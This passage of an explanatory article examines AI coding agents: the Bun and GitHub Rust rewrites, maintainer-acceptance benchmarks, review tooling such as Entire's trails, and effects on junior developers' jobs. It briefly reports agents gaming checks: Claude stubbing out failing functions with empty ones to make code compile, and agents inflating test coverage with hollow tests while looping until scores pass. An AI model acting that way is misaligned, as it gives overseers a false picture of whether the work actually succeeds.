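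Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June 17. Sumner writes that Claude Code started slightly faster, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, along with the number of a Bun version that the project hadn't yet released.

GitHub's bigger but slower rewrite moved the program behind Copilot's agent, which handles sessions, tools and calls to AI models, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the AI cost about $120,000, and the work took roughly three weeks of one engineer's time, spread over three and a half months. The engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

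GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense. Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections that let other programs use the new code, so the three weeks leave out a good deal of human work. But no one read all 800,000 lines. The team merged the code in 128 pull requests (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), an average of at least 6,250 lines each.

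The two projects managed risk differently. Sumner replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub replaced one component at a time and released 135 versions along the way. Downie (2026) explains in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing tests ran against the replacement code throughout. If users reported a fault after a release, GitHub's developers could first check the few components they had just replaced. Sumner had to rely on the tests to catch nearly every fault before he merged.

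Sumner writes that without agents, the Bun team would have kept fixing the crashes one by one. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Neither team would have paid for the work at the old price, so it would be misleading to say that agents saved Bun three years of engineering work. Bun gained a program with fewer crashes, which has value, but not necessarily as much as three engineers' salaries for a year.

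### Why new design is harder

A rewrite suits agents well because the old program acts as a specification. For example, an agent replacing an online shop's delivery fee code can run the old and new versions on 10,000 past orders and look for differences. A new shop has no old program to compare against, so someone has to decide what happens when a customer has two addresses, and no test can show whether that decision was sensible. Engineer's Codex makes the same argument about screen layout, which developers often settle by trial and error.

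Tests also stop an agent from taking shortcuts. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. An empty function compiles but can't pass a test of what the old function did. But if an agent writes both a new feature and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will still pass.

Even a rewrite can go wrong where the old behaviour is hidden. Bun's rewrite had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then broke. One came from a necessary step that the old code carried out inside a check. Zig ran the check in every version, but Rust leaves that kind of check, and everything inside it, out of the release version that users receive. The code looked the same in both languages and worked in the developers' version, so the fault appeared only in the release version.

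Agents can also build new products, according to two company accounts. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) is about a Microsoft product that carries out office tasks for its users. The team started with an empty repository in January and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later, with agents writing most of the code. OpenAI also started without any human-written code and built a product in five months with three engineers and its own agent, Codex.

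| Project | Kind | Engineers | Time | Size | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Rewrite | 1 | 11 days to the merge | 535,496 old lines | 1 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Rewrite | 1, with colleagues' help | 14.5 weeks | Over 800,000 new lines | 128 |
| OpenAI's product | New | 3 | 5 months | About 1 million lines | About 1,500 |
| Copilot Cowork | New | "A handful" at first | About 4.5 months to release | No line count published | 1,211 on October 21 alone |

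These projects show that a count of pull requests is a poor measure of productivity. On that day in October, nine Microsoft engineers merged an average of 135 pull requests each, while OpenAI's engineers averaged 3.5 a day. It's hard to believe that Microsoft's engineers did almost 40 times as much useful work. They had probably divided their work into much smaller changes. At 135 in an eight-hour day, an engineer would have under four minutes for each, so they left most checking to automated tests and other agents and looked closely only at the riskier changes. This removed much of the human review, which can become the new limit on speed.

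Both companies sell the tools they used, and neither account compares the result with what the same engineers would have built by hand. The accounts are good evidence that a small team can now build a large new product mainly with agents, but weaker evidence of how much time that saves. A new product's quality is also harder to judge than a rewrite's, because its makers decide when it is finished, whereas a rewrite has to match the old program.

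### Would a maintainer merge it?

Passing tests doesn't make a change good enough to merge. In a study METR (2026) published in March, maintainers of open-source projects judged agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark whose scores Dohmke had tried to predict. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency. At that rate, an agent that scored 60% would have fixed only about 30% of the bugs to a maintainer's satisfaction.

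The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments as a colleague would. METR therefore treated the result as a warning about test scores, not as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a test of whether a project's maintainer would actually merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the test gives the agent a real repository and one problem to solve. Besides running hidden tests, it grades the change against criteria from the maintainers, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact.

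Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, uses larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero.

The instructions deliberately leave things out. For example, they may mention a bug in one part of a program but not the same bug in a similar part. In the online shop, a customer might report a wrong delivery fee on the website when the phone app has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the website has done what the customer asked, but a maintainer would expect it to check the app too. Many other tests spell out every requirement, so an agent can do well on them without this kind of judgement.

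| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The best and worst of these models were only about 10 percentage points apart on the older version but are almost 28 points apart on the newer one, so the choice of model matters much more when the task is large and the instructions are vague. In November, Anthropic released a newer model that it says is better at coding (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best score may be higher by now.

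If all tasks count equally, the share of Opus 5.5's changes that would be acceptable to a maintainer is at least as high as its score of 45.5%. It can be higher because a change that passes every blocking criterion can still lose marks on the others. For example, a model that earns 90% on one task and zero on another for failing a blocking criterion scores 45%, although half of its changes avoided a blocking fault.

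A team can have a 90% AI-written share even when half of its agents' first attempts aren't good enough, because rejected attempts don't count as merged code. If each attempt had an independent 45.5% chance of being acceptable, and the developer recognised every bad one, the agent would produce an acceptable change within three attempts 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a project once will often misunderstand it again. But a developer can explain what was wrong, which FrontierCode doesn't allow, and FrontierCode's tasks are harder than most everyday changes.

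The important assumption is that someone recognises the bad attempts. A team that merged its agents' first attempts every time would have an AI-written share at least as high as a team that rejected half of them, and probably higher.

### Faults that appear after the merge

The number of faults depends on the volume of code as well as the fault rate. Suppose people and agents both make one serious mistake per 1,000 lines, and two teams that each wrote 10,000 lines a month now have AI write 90% of their code. If the first team replaces 9,000 of its lines with agents' code, it still has ten serious mistakes a month. If the second keeps writing 10,000 lines and adds 90,000 from agents, it has 100, and would have to cut its fault rate by 90% to keep the total at ten.

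Bun's 19 known regressions come to about one for every 28,000 lines of the old program, which is impressively few, though the count leaves out faults that nobody had found by July. The agents were also translating code that people had been debugging for five years, and they had more than a million automatic checks to work with. A team building a new feature has neither advantage and will probably do worse.

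Sumner also lists 128 bugs that the rewrite fixed, and a test that built the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. Some of the improvement comes from Rust, which automatically frees memory that the old code sometimes failed to release. But Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to move fast and take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, which led to mediocre engineering. If so, any careful second pass would have improved the code, whether in Zig or Rust.

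The security of the new code depended on continued checking after the merge. The team completed 11 rounds of security review with another of Anthropic's tools. It also set up a system that constantly feeds Bun's file-reading code odd or damaged input to see what breaks. That had led to about 15 more pull requests, which people review. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of the language's memory rules, often because the code has to work with older C or C++ libraries.

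People's code isn't a perfect standard for comparison, either. While Cognition was checking its FrontierCode tasks, an agent found a security hole in a change that a project had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's solution differs from the one the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the originals had overlooked.

The evidence is more disputed for code that no one checks this thoroughly. The Next Web argues that AI helps developers release code sooner, but that the bugs appear later and maintenance costs grow. It cites researchers at SMU who recommend treating an agent's code like a junior developer's, with a full review and people in charge of architecture and security. That advice is sensible whether agents make more mistakes than people or the same number, so it doesn't show which is true.

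Researchers who compare AI-written and human-written code in public repositories face the labelling problem again, because they will misclassify many commits if they count every unlabelled one as human. Suppose 4% of AI-written commits contain a serious bug, compared with 2% of human ones. If agents wrote half of the unlabelled commits, 3% of that group will contain one, and the gap will appear to be half its real size. If agents made fewer mistakes than people, the same mixing would hide part of their advantage.

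Maintainability takes even longer to measure. A poorly organised function may work for a year before a developer has to change it and finds the same rule repeated in six places. Most code from capable agents, including Entire's, is too new to have been tested this way, so even an excellent record so far wouldn't show how easily a new team could maintain it in 2030.

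## What engineers do when agents write the code

An engineer whose agents write every line still has to decide what the code should do, check that it does it, and fix the damage if it doesn't. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026) follows a change in which an agent alters how a service retries failed requests. A mistake in a change like that can be expensive for an online shop. If the shop asks a payment company to charge a customer's card and gets no answer, it should try again. But if the charge went through and only the answer got lost, a second attempt charges the customer twice.

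### From an intention to a running product

An agent told to "retry failed payments" could do exactly that and still charge customers twice. So the engineer has to work out what the shop wants, perhaps at most three attempts and never two charges for one order. That depends mostly on knowing the business. Dolezal asks teams what they are trying to do with AI and finds they don't always have a good answer right away.

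Then the engineer divides the work. One agent might change the payment code while another changes the page where customers see their orders. If the first marks an unanswered payment "pending" and the second expects "unknown", each part can pass its own tests but fail when the two are combined. Somebody has to settle such details before the agents start, much as Sumner spent three hours on a translation guide before rewriting Bun.

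The agents also need facts that aren't in the code. Suppose the payment company ignores a repeated charge if both requests carry the same reference number. If an engineer includes this fact in the instructions, the agent can make a short, safe change. Without it, the agent may build an elaborate system for tracking payments and introduce new bugs.

Once the instructions are ready, one engineer can run several agents at once. Grebenyuk (2026), in *Bring Receipts*, describes a routine that takes the next few bug reports for an iPhone app and fixes each in a separate copy of the code, with its own simulated phone. The separate copies stop the agents from overwriting one another's files. Hutchison (2026), in *The Agent That Never Merges*, describes a similar system at the company Vycari. Its agents sort through reported problems, plan the fixes and write them overnight, but leave every merge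 to a person.

Grebenyuk wants evidence that an agent's fix works, which he can check in about a minute without running the new code himself. The agent first has to reproduce the bug in a version without the fix, and it stops if it can't. It then supplies screenshots from before and after and, where the logic allows, a test that fails without the fix. For the shop, the important test would let the charge succeed, discard the payment company's response and check that the customer pays only once. A test in which the payment company is offline would pass even if the new code charged people twice, so someone has to think of the harder case.

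The engineer then reviews the change, usually starting with the diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. Dolezal says that if reviewers can't tell why an agent changed a retry limit, they need to see the instructions and test results as well as the diff. In his example, the merged code needs a separate approval before it is put into use.

If the shop still charges 400 customers twice on a Saturday night, an engineer has to switch off the new code, arrange refunds and find out what happened. Agents can help with all of that, but the customers will complain to the shop, and its manager will want to talk to whoever approved the change. A rule like Hutchison's at least makes clear who approved it.

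### Entire's record of agent sessions

Six months later, another engineer may find the limit of three attempts and wonder whether it matters. The diff shows when the limit appeared, but the reason was in a conversation with an agent, and that conversation closed long ago. In *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, Dohmke (2026) calls session logs, the records of such conversations, "now the most important artifact in software development". He presents this as a hypothesis, and Entire's product depends on it.

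Entire defines a session as the complete record of an interaction with an agent, including the prompts, the answers, the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. When the engineer or the agent commits, Entire's software saves the context behind that commit as a checkpoint and puts the checkpoint's ID in the commit message. A long session can produce many checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. The software stores all this in the repository without adding commits to the engineer's working branch. Scarlett (2026), writing for Entire, explains that colleagues can then look up how a change came about instead of having only the diff.

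Entire also records who wrote what, much as Git AI does, and can add the agent's and the human's shares of the code to the commit message, according to Entire's glossary. These records would be an imperfect test of Dohmke's claim about his teams, because recording sometimes starts late or fails to start. Users can attach a missing session afterwards, but if nobody does, lines that an agent wrote could presumably be counted as human-written.

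The records can expose private information. Cornelißen (2026), in *Entire öffnet Forge*, warns that anyone who can read a repository can also read its prompts and answers, so those in a public repository are open to everyone. Entire removes passwords and other secrets before saving the records, but describes this as only a safety net. An engineer who pastes a customer's complaint into a prompt could accidentally publish it.

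Dohmke also expects the records of agent sessions to make review far faster. That's less obvious, because a session can be much longer than the change it produced. At Git AI's average of 20 generated lines for each one that reaches production, a 200-line change would have 4,000 generated lines behind it, plus the conversation. Hardly anyone will read all that. A reviewer can search it for the reason behind a retry limit, for example, but only after noticing that the limit is odd.

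A short summary may do more for everyday review. Guildwise HQ's *Evidence blocks for faster review of agent pull requests* (2026) attributes most delays to reviewers having to reconstruct the agent's task, the commands it used and the parts of the code it didn't touch. The company suggests that agents put this information at the top of each pull request, including any failed commands and skipped checks. An agent can get its own summary wrong, so it helps that the format calls for results pasted from the log.

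### Trails in place of pull requests

InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Entire built its platform on the premise that pull requests don't suit agents that write, review and revise code at high speed. Dohmke's reasoning, as Cornelißen summarises it, is that when coding agents and review agents answer each other's comments, the pull request turns into a long log that only agents read, and the person deciding whether to merge can't find anything useful in it.

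Entire's replacement is the trail, which groups the original intention, the checkpoints and a summary of the work. According to the company's glossary, "Teams review the trail instead of the raw diff." Each time someone uploads new code, several review agents, which Entire calls runners, examine it separately. Each runner gives a score and a reason. The trail shows the latest scores with those from the previous five runs, so an engineer can see whether they have settled. Many of Entire's own repositories score each change for security, "slop" (careless AI output) and whether it needs human review.

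Runners also report individual problems, called findings. Entire's home page, *The Git forge for agents*, shows a serious one, in which a missing check lets any signed-in user read other teams' discussions, and a minor one, in which long invoice amounts overlap a label on narrow screens. An open finding blocks the merge until someone resolves or dismisses it, and a team can also require passing tests or a person's approval.

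The sample trail on the same page has a risk score of 7%, and a named person has approved it. So even in its advertising, Entire keeps a human in the process, though that person may not have read the code.

A 7% risk score is hard to interpret. If it's a real probability, about 7 in 100 changes with that score should cause trouble, and a team could check this by following 100 of them for a few months. Otherwise it's an AI's opinion expressed as a number. Entire's *runner*, the reference page for the command that sets up runners, labels the command experimental. The command can adapt the runners to a repository using that repository's documentation, earlier findings and, by default, its 20 most recent pull requests. This should make the scores more relevant, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

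Salesforce's *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI Generated Code* describes a stricter approach. A team there tests each AI check on a large set of real merged pull requests. The check only gives advice at first, and may block merges once it has proved accurate enough. Entire's customers could do the same with their own history, since they already know which of last year's changes they had to undo.

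Scores can also stop measuring quality once agents work towards them. Entire's home page invites customers to let agents "loop until evals are green", meaning that they keep revising until every score is acceptable. Some revisions will fix real faults. But one of the sample scores is test coverage, usually the percentage of the code that runs during testing, and an agent can raise it by adding tests that run payment code without checking how much the customer paid.

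Entire's tutorial *Run Cross-Agent Reviews on Agent Work* has the user ask the agent Codex to build a departure board for an imaginary airport. Codex and Claude Code then review the work, and Codex combines their reports into a verdict, so the agent that wrote the code also reviews it and judges the reviews. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both, but the second reviewer adds nothing if they miss the same faults. Using a reviewer built on a different model is some protection against this, and Entire could easily have had Claude Code give the verdict too. The tutorial lets the user decide which findings to fix, and has them tell the agent to keep the code "simple enough to review".

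Runners cost money each time they run. Cornelißen reports that Entire's hosting and Trails are free, but customers pay in advance for the AI models that do the reviewing once they have used an initial $100 of credit. When the money runs out, the review agents stop and everything else keeps working. A team that relies on these agents should make sure a missing score blocks a merge.

### Whether people should still read the code

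Dohmke expects most developers to stop looking at the code AI writes, and his company earns money if they do. Other engineers, such as Joseph Machado, still read every line. Both habits are responses to a change that *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes. Review used to keep up with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph.

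GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*. That is about five times the 1.4 billion Dolezal gives for April. The increase overstates how much more engineers have to read, because reviewers mostly deal with pull requests, which grew only about two and a half times between March and September. Agents probably make many small commits that nobody reviews individually.

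Even so, reading everything can take most of the working day. If agents write 10,000 lines a day for five engineers who each read 300 lines an hour, each would need nearly seven hours a day to read a fifth of the code. The team can limit how much the agents write, skim the code, or choose which parts to read.

Guildwise HQ cites a 2026 simulation in which more changes led to faster delivery only where reviewers had time for them. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but the task-list company Todoist had the same problem in practice. By August 2025, its pull requests were growing by at least 10% a month, enough to triple in a year, and reviews were holding engineers up. *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that the company built in response. It now runs about 4,500 reviews a month at under $2 each, so it costs less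 than $9,000 a month. Todoist uses it alongside human review.

Machado's habit is therefore sustainable for someone who limits their agents' output, but much less so for a team that wants its agents to work at full speed. Reading every line is also less of a safeguard than it seems. Guildwise HQ describes an observational study in which 100 developers chose between AI-generated pieces of code. They often scanned quickly for signs of security problems instead of reviewing the code thoroughly. The tasks were short exercises in C, so the study doesn't directly test how people review an agent's pull request. But a tired engineer with 30 pull requests waiting is unlikely to be more careful than those volunteers were.

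The evidence that AI reviewers can take over is also thin. Grebenyuk has one agent review each fix before the pull request opens, and a second check how it fits the rest of the program, for instance whether it duplicates existing code. The repository's AI reviewer flagged 10 of 23 pull requests before he introduced the early review and 1 of 11 afterwards, that one for something trivial. With numbers this small, luck alone would produce such a drop about one time in twenty. A larger problem is that the repository's reviewer is itself an AI, so it may have flagged fewer pull requests because the faults were gone or because neither AI detects the ones that remain. Only a count of bugs that users found later could distinguish these explanations.

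Whether people can safely skip reading most of the code depends on the faults AI reviewers miss. In the invented figures below, 10 of a team's 100 changes contain a serious fault.

| How the team reviews | Changes a person reads | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person skims everything and notices 6 faults | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| AI picks 20 changes, 8 of them faulty, and a person reads those closely | 20 | 8 | 2 |
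| AI picks 20 changes, 5 of them faulty, and a person reads those closely | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Selective reading works better than skimming in the second row but worse in the third, and the team can't tell from the scores which row describes its situation. It could find out by also reading a random sample of the changes that the AI passed. In the second row, 2 of the 80 unread changes are faulty, so an engineer would have to read about 40 of them to find one. That's tedious but feasible, and a team that merges on scores without doing it is relying on scores it hasn't checked.

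How closely code should be read also depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. Osmani notes that someone who works alone on a program nobody uses yet has different problems from a team that looks after a decade-old one. A hobby project such as a departure board for an imaginary airport doesn't need line-by-line reading, but someone should read the code that charges customers' cards. For code like that, Machado has the better case until we know what a reviewer misses. For most of what agents write, though, Dohmke is probably right that close reading will become rare, because there is too much code to read that way.

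Teams that stop reading code also lose a way of learning how the system fits together. Osmani recalls that engineers used to learn this by reading one another's diffs, without anybody planning it. The people who told Ronacher that they no longer knew what was in their own code may have been missing this. Session records help somewhat by letting an engineer look up one decision at a time, but an engineer who has never read the payment code won't know that retries are the dangerous part.

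Companies that sell coding agents now sell code review too. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Customers who use it to check Claude Code's work buy both the code and the review from Anthropic.

### The intern Entire took on at 14

If the remaining work is mostly judgement, it matters how people learn that judgement. Entire once took on a 14-year-old intern. Dohmke thinks such an intern can match a senior engineer's output but must still learn the craft.

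The first half is believable if output means working code. A bright 14-year-old can describe an app to an agent as clearly as many adults can, and the agent writes code equally fast for both. But the teenager might well ask for payment retries without mentioning double charges, see the tests pass and merge the code. A senior engineer who once had to refund 400 people would think of double charges at once, though both would produce the same number of lines that day.

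One intern can't show what young people in general could do, and a 14-year-old who gets into a software start-up is presumably exceptional. The second half of Dohmke's view matters more to employers. Junior engineers have traditionally learned by making small repairs and reading other people's comments on them. Agents now make many of those repairs, and review agents write many of the comments. A company can still teach beginners, for example by having them find and explain the flaw in an agent's rejected attempt. But it has to set aside time for this, because beginners no longer learn as much from work the company needed done anyway.

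### Young developers' jobs

Employers may also hire fewer beginners. The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025), used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 on those payrolls was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. More experienced developers fared much better.

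That fall was measured, but the economists' case that AI caused it rests on comparisons. After allowing for company-wide changes, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. A firm that cut all its staff by a tenth would not have contributed to that 13%. The pattern also held when they left out technology companies.

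There are other explanations. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made investors less willing to pay for growth. That year, American tax rules also began requiring companies to spread the deduction for software development over several years, so developers became more expensive to employ. The comparison within companies accounts for some of these effects, but it doesn't fully account for a firm that keeps its experienced developers and stops hiring beginners because they take time to train.

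Claude Code came out only five months before the data end, so teams that work as Dohmke's do now can't have caused much of the decline. Employers might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do junior work soon, and payroll records would look the same in that case. The study also can't show how agents have affected hiring since July 2025, when its data end.

### The fall in computing enrolment

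Students seem to be reacting to the shift towards AI-written code. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at US institutions fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse enrolment records. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students doesn't explain the fall. The two-year fall was 18%, which implies a drop of about 7% the year before.

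A 12% fall in one year is remarkable because most students in any year were already enrolled the year before. If the four year-groups were normally equal in size and only the newest shrank, it would have to be about half its usual size. Presumably some older students also left or changed subject.

Business Standard (October 2026) reported the figures under the headline *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, but the Clearinghouse's count doesn't include students' reasons. Some may have given up on computing because they believe AI will do the work. Others may have seen older friends fail to find jobs, which could be due to interest rates as easily as to AI. Some may have moved to data science or related degrees that are counted separately. The two-year fall was steeper in graduate programmes, at 27%. Many of those students come from abroad, so visa rules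 and the cost of studying in the US could account for part of it.

Enrolment is also a poor guide to how many engineers companies need today. It reflects what teenagers and their parents expected when they applied, and anyone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will be looking for work in 2030.
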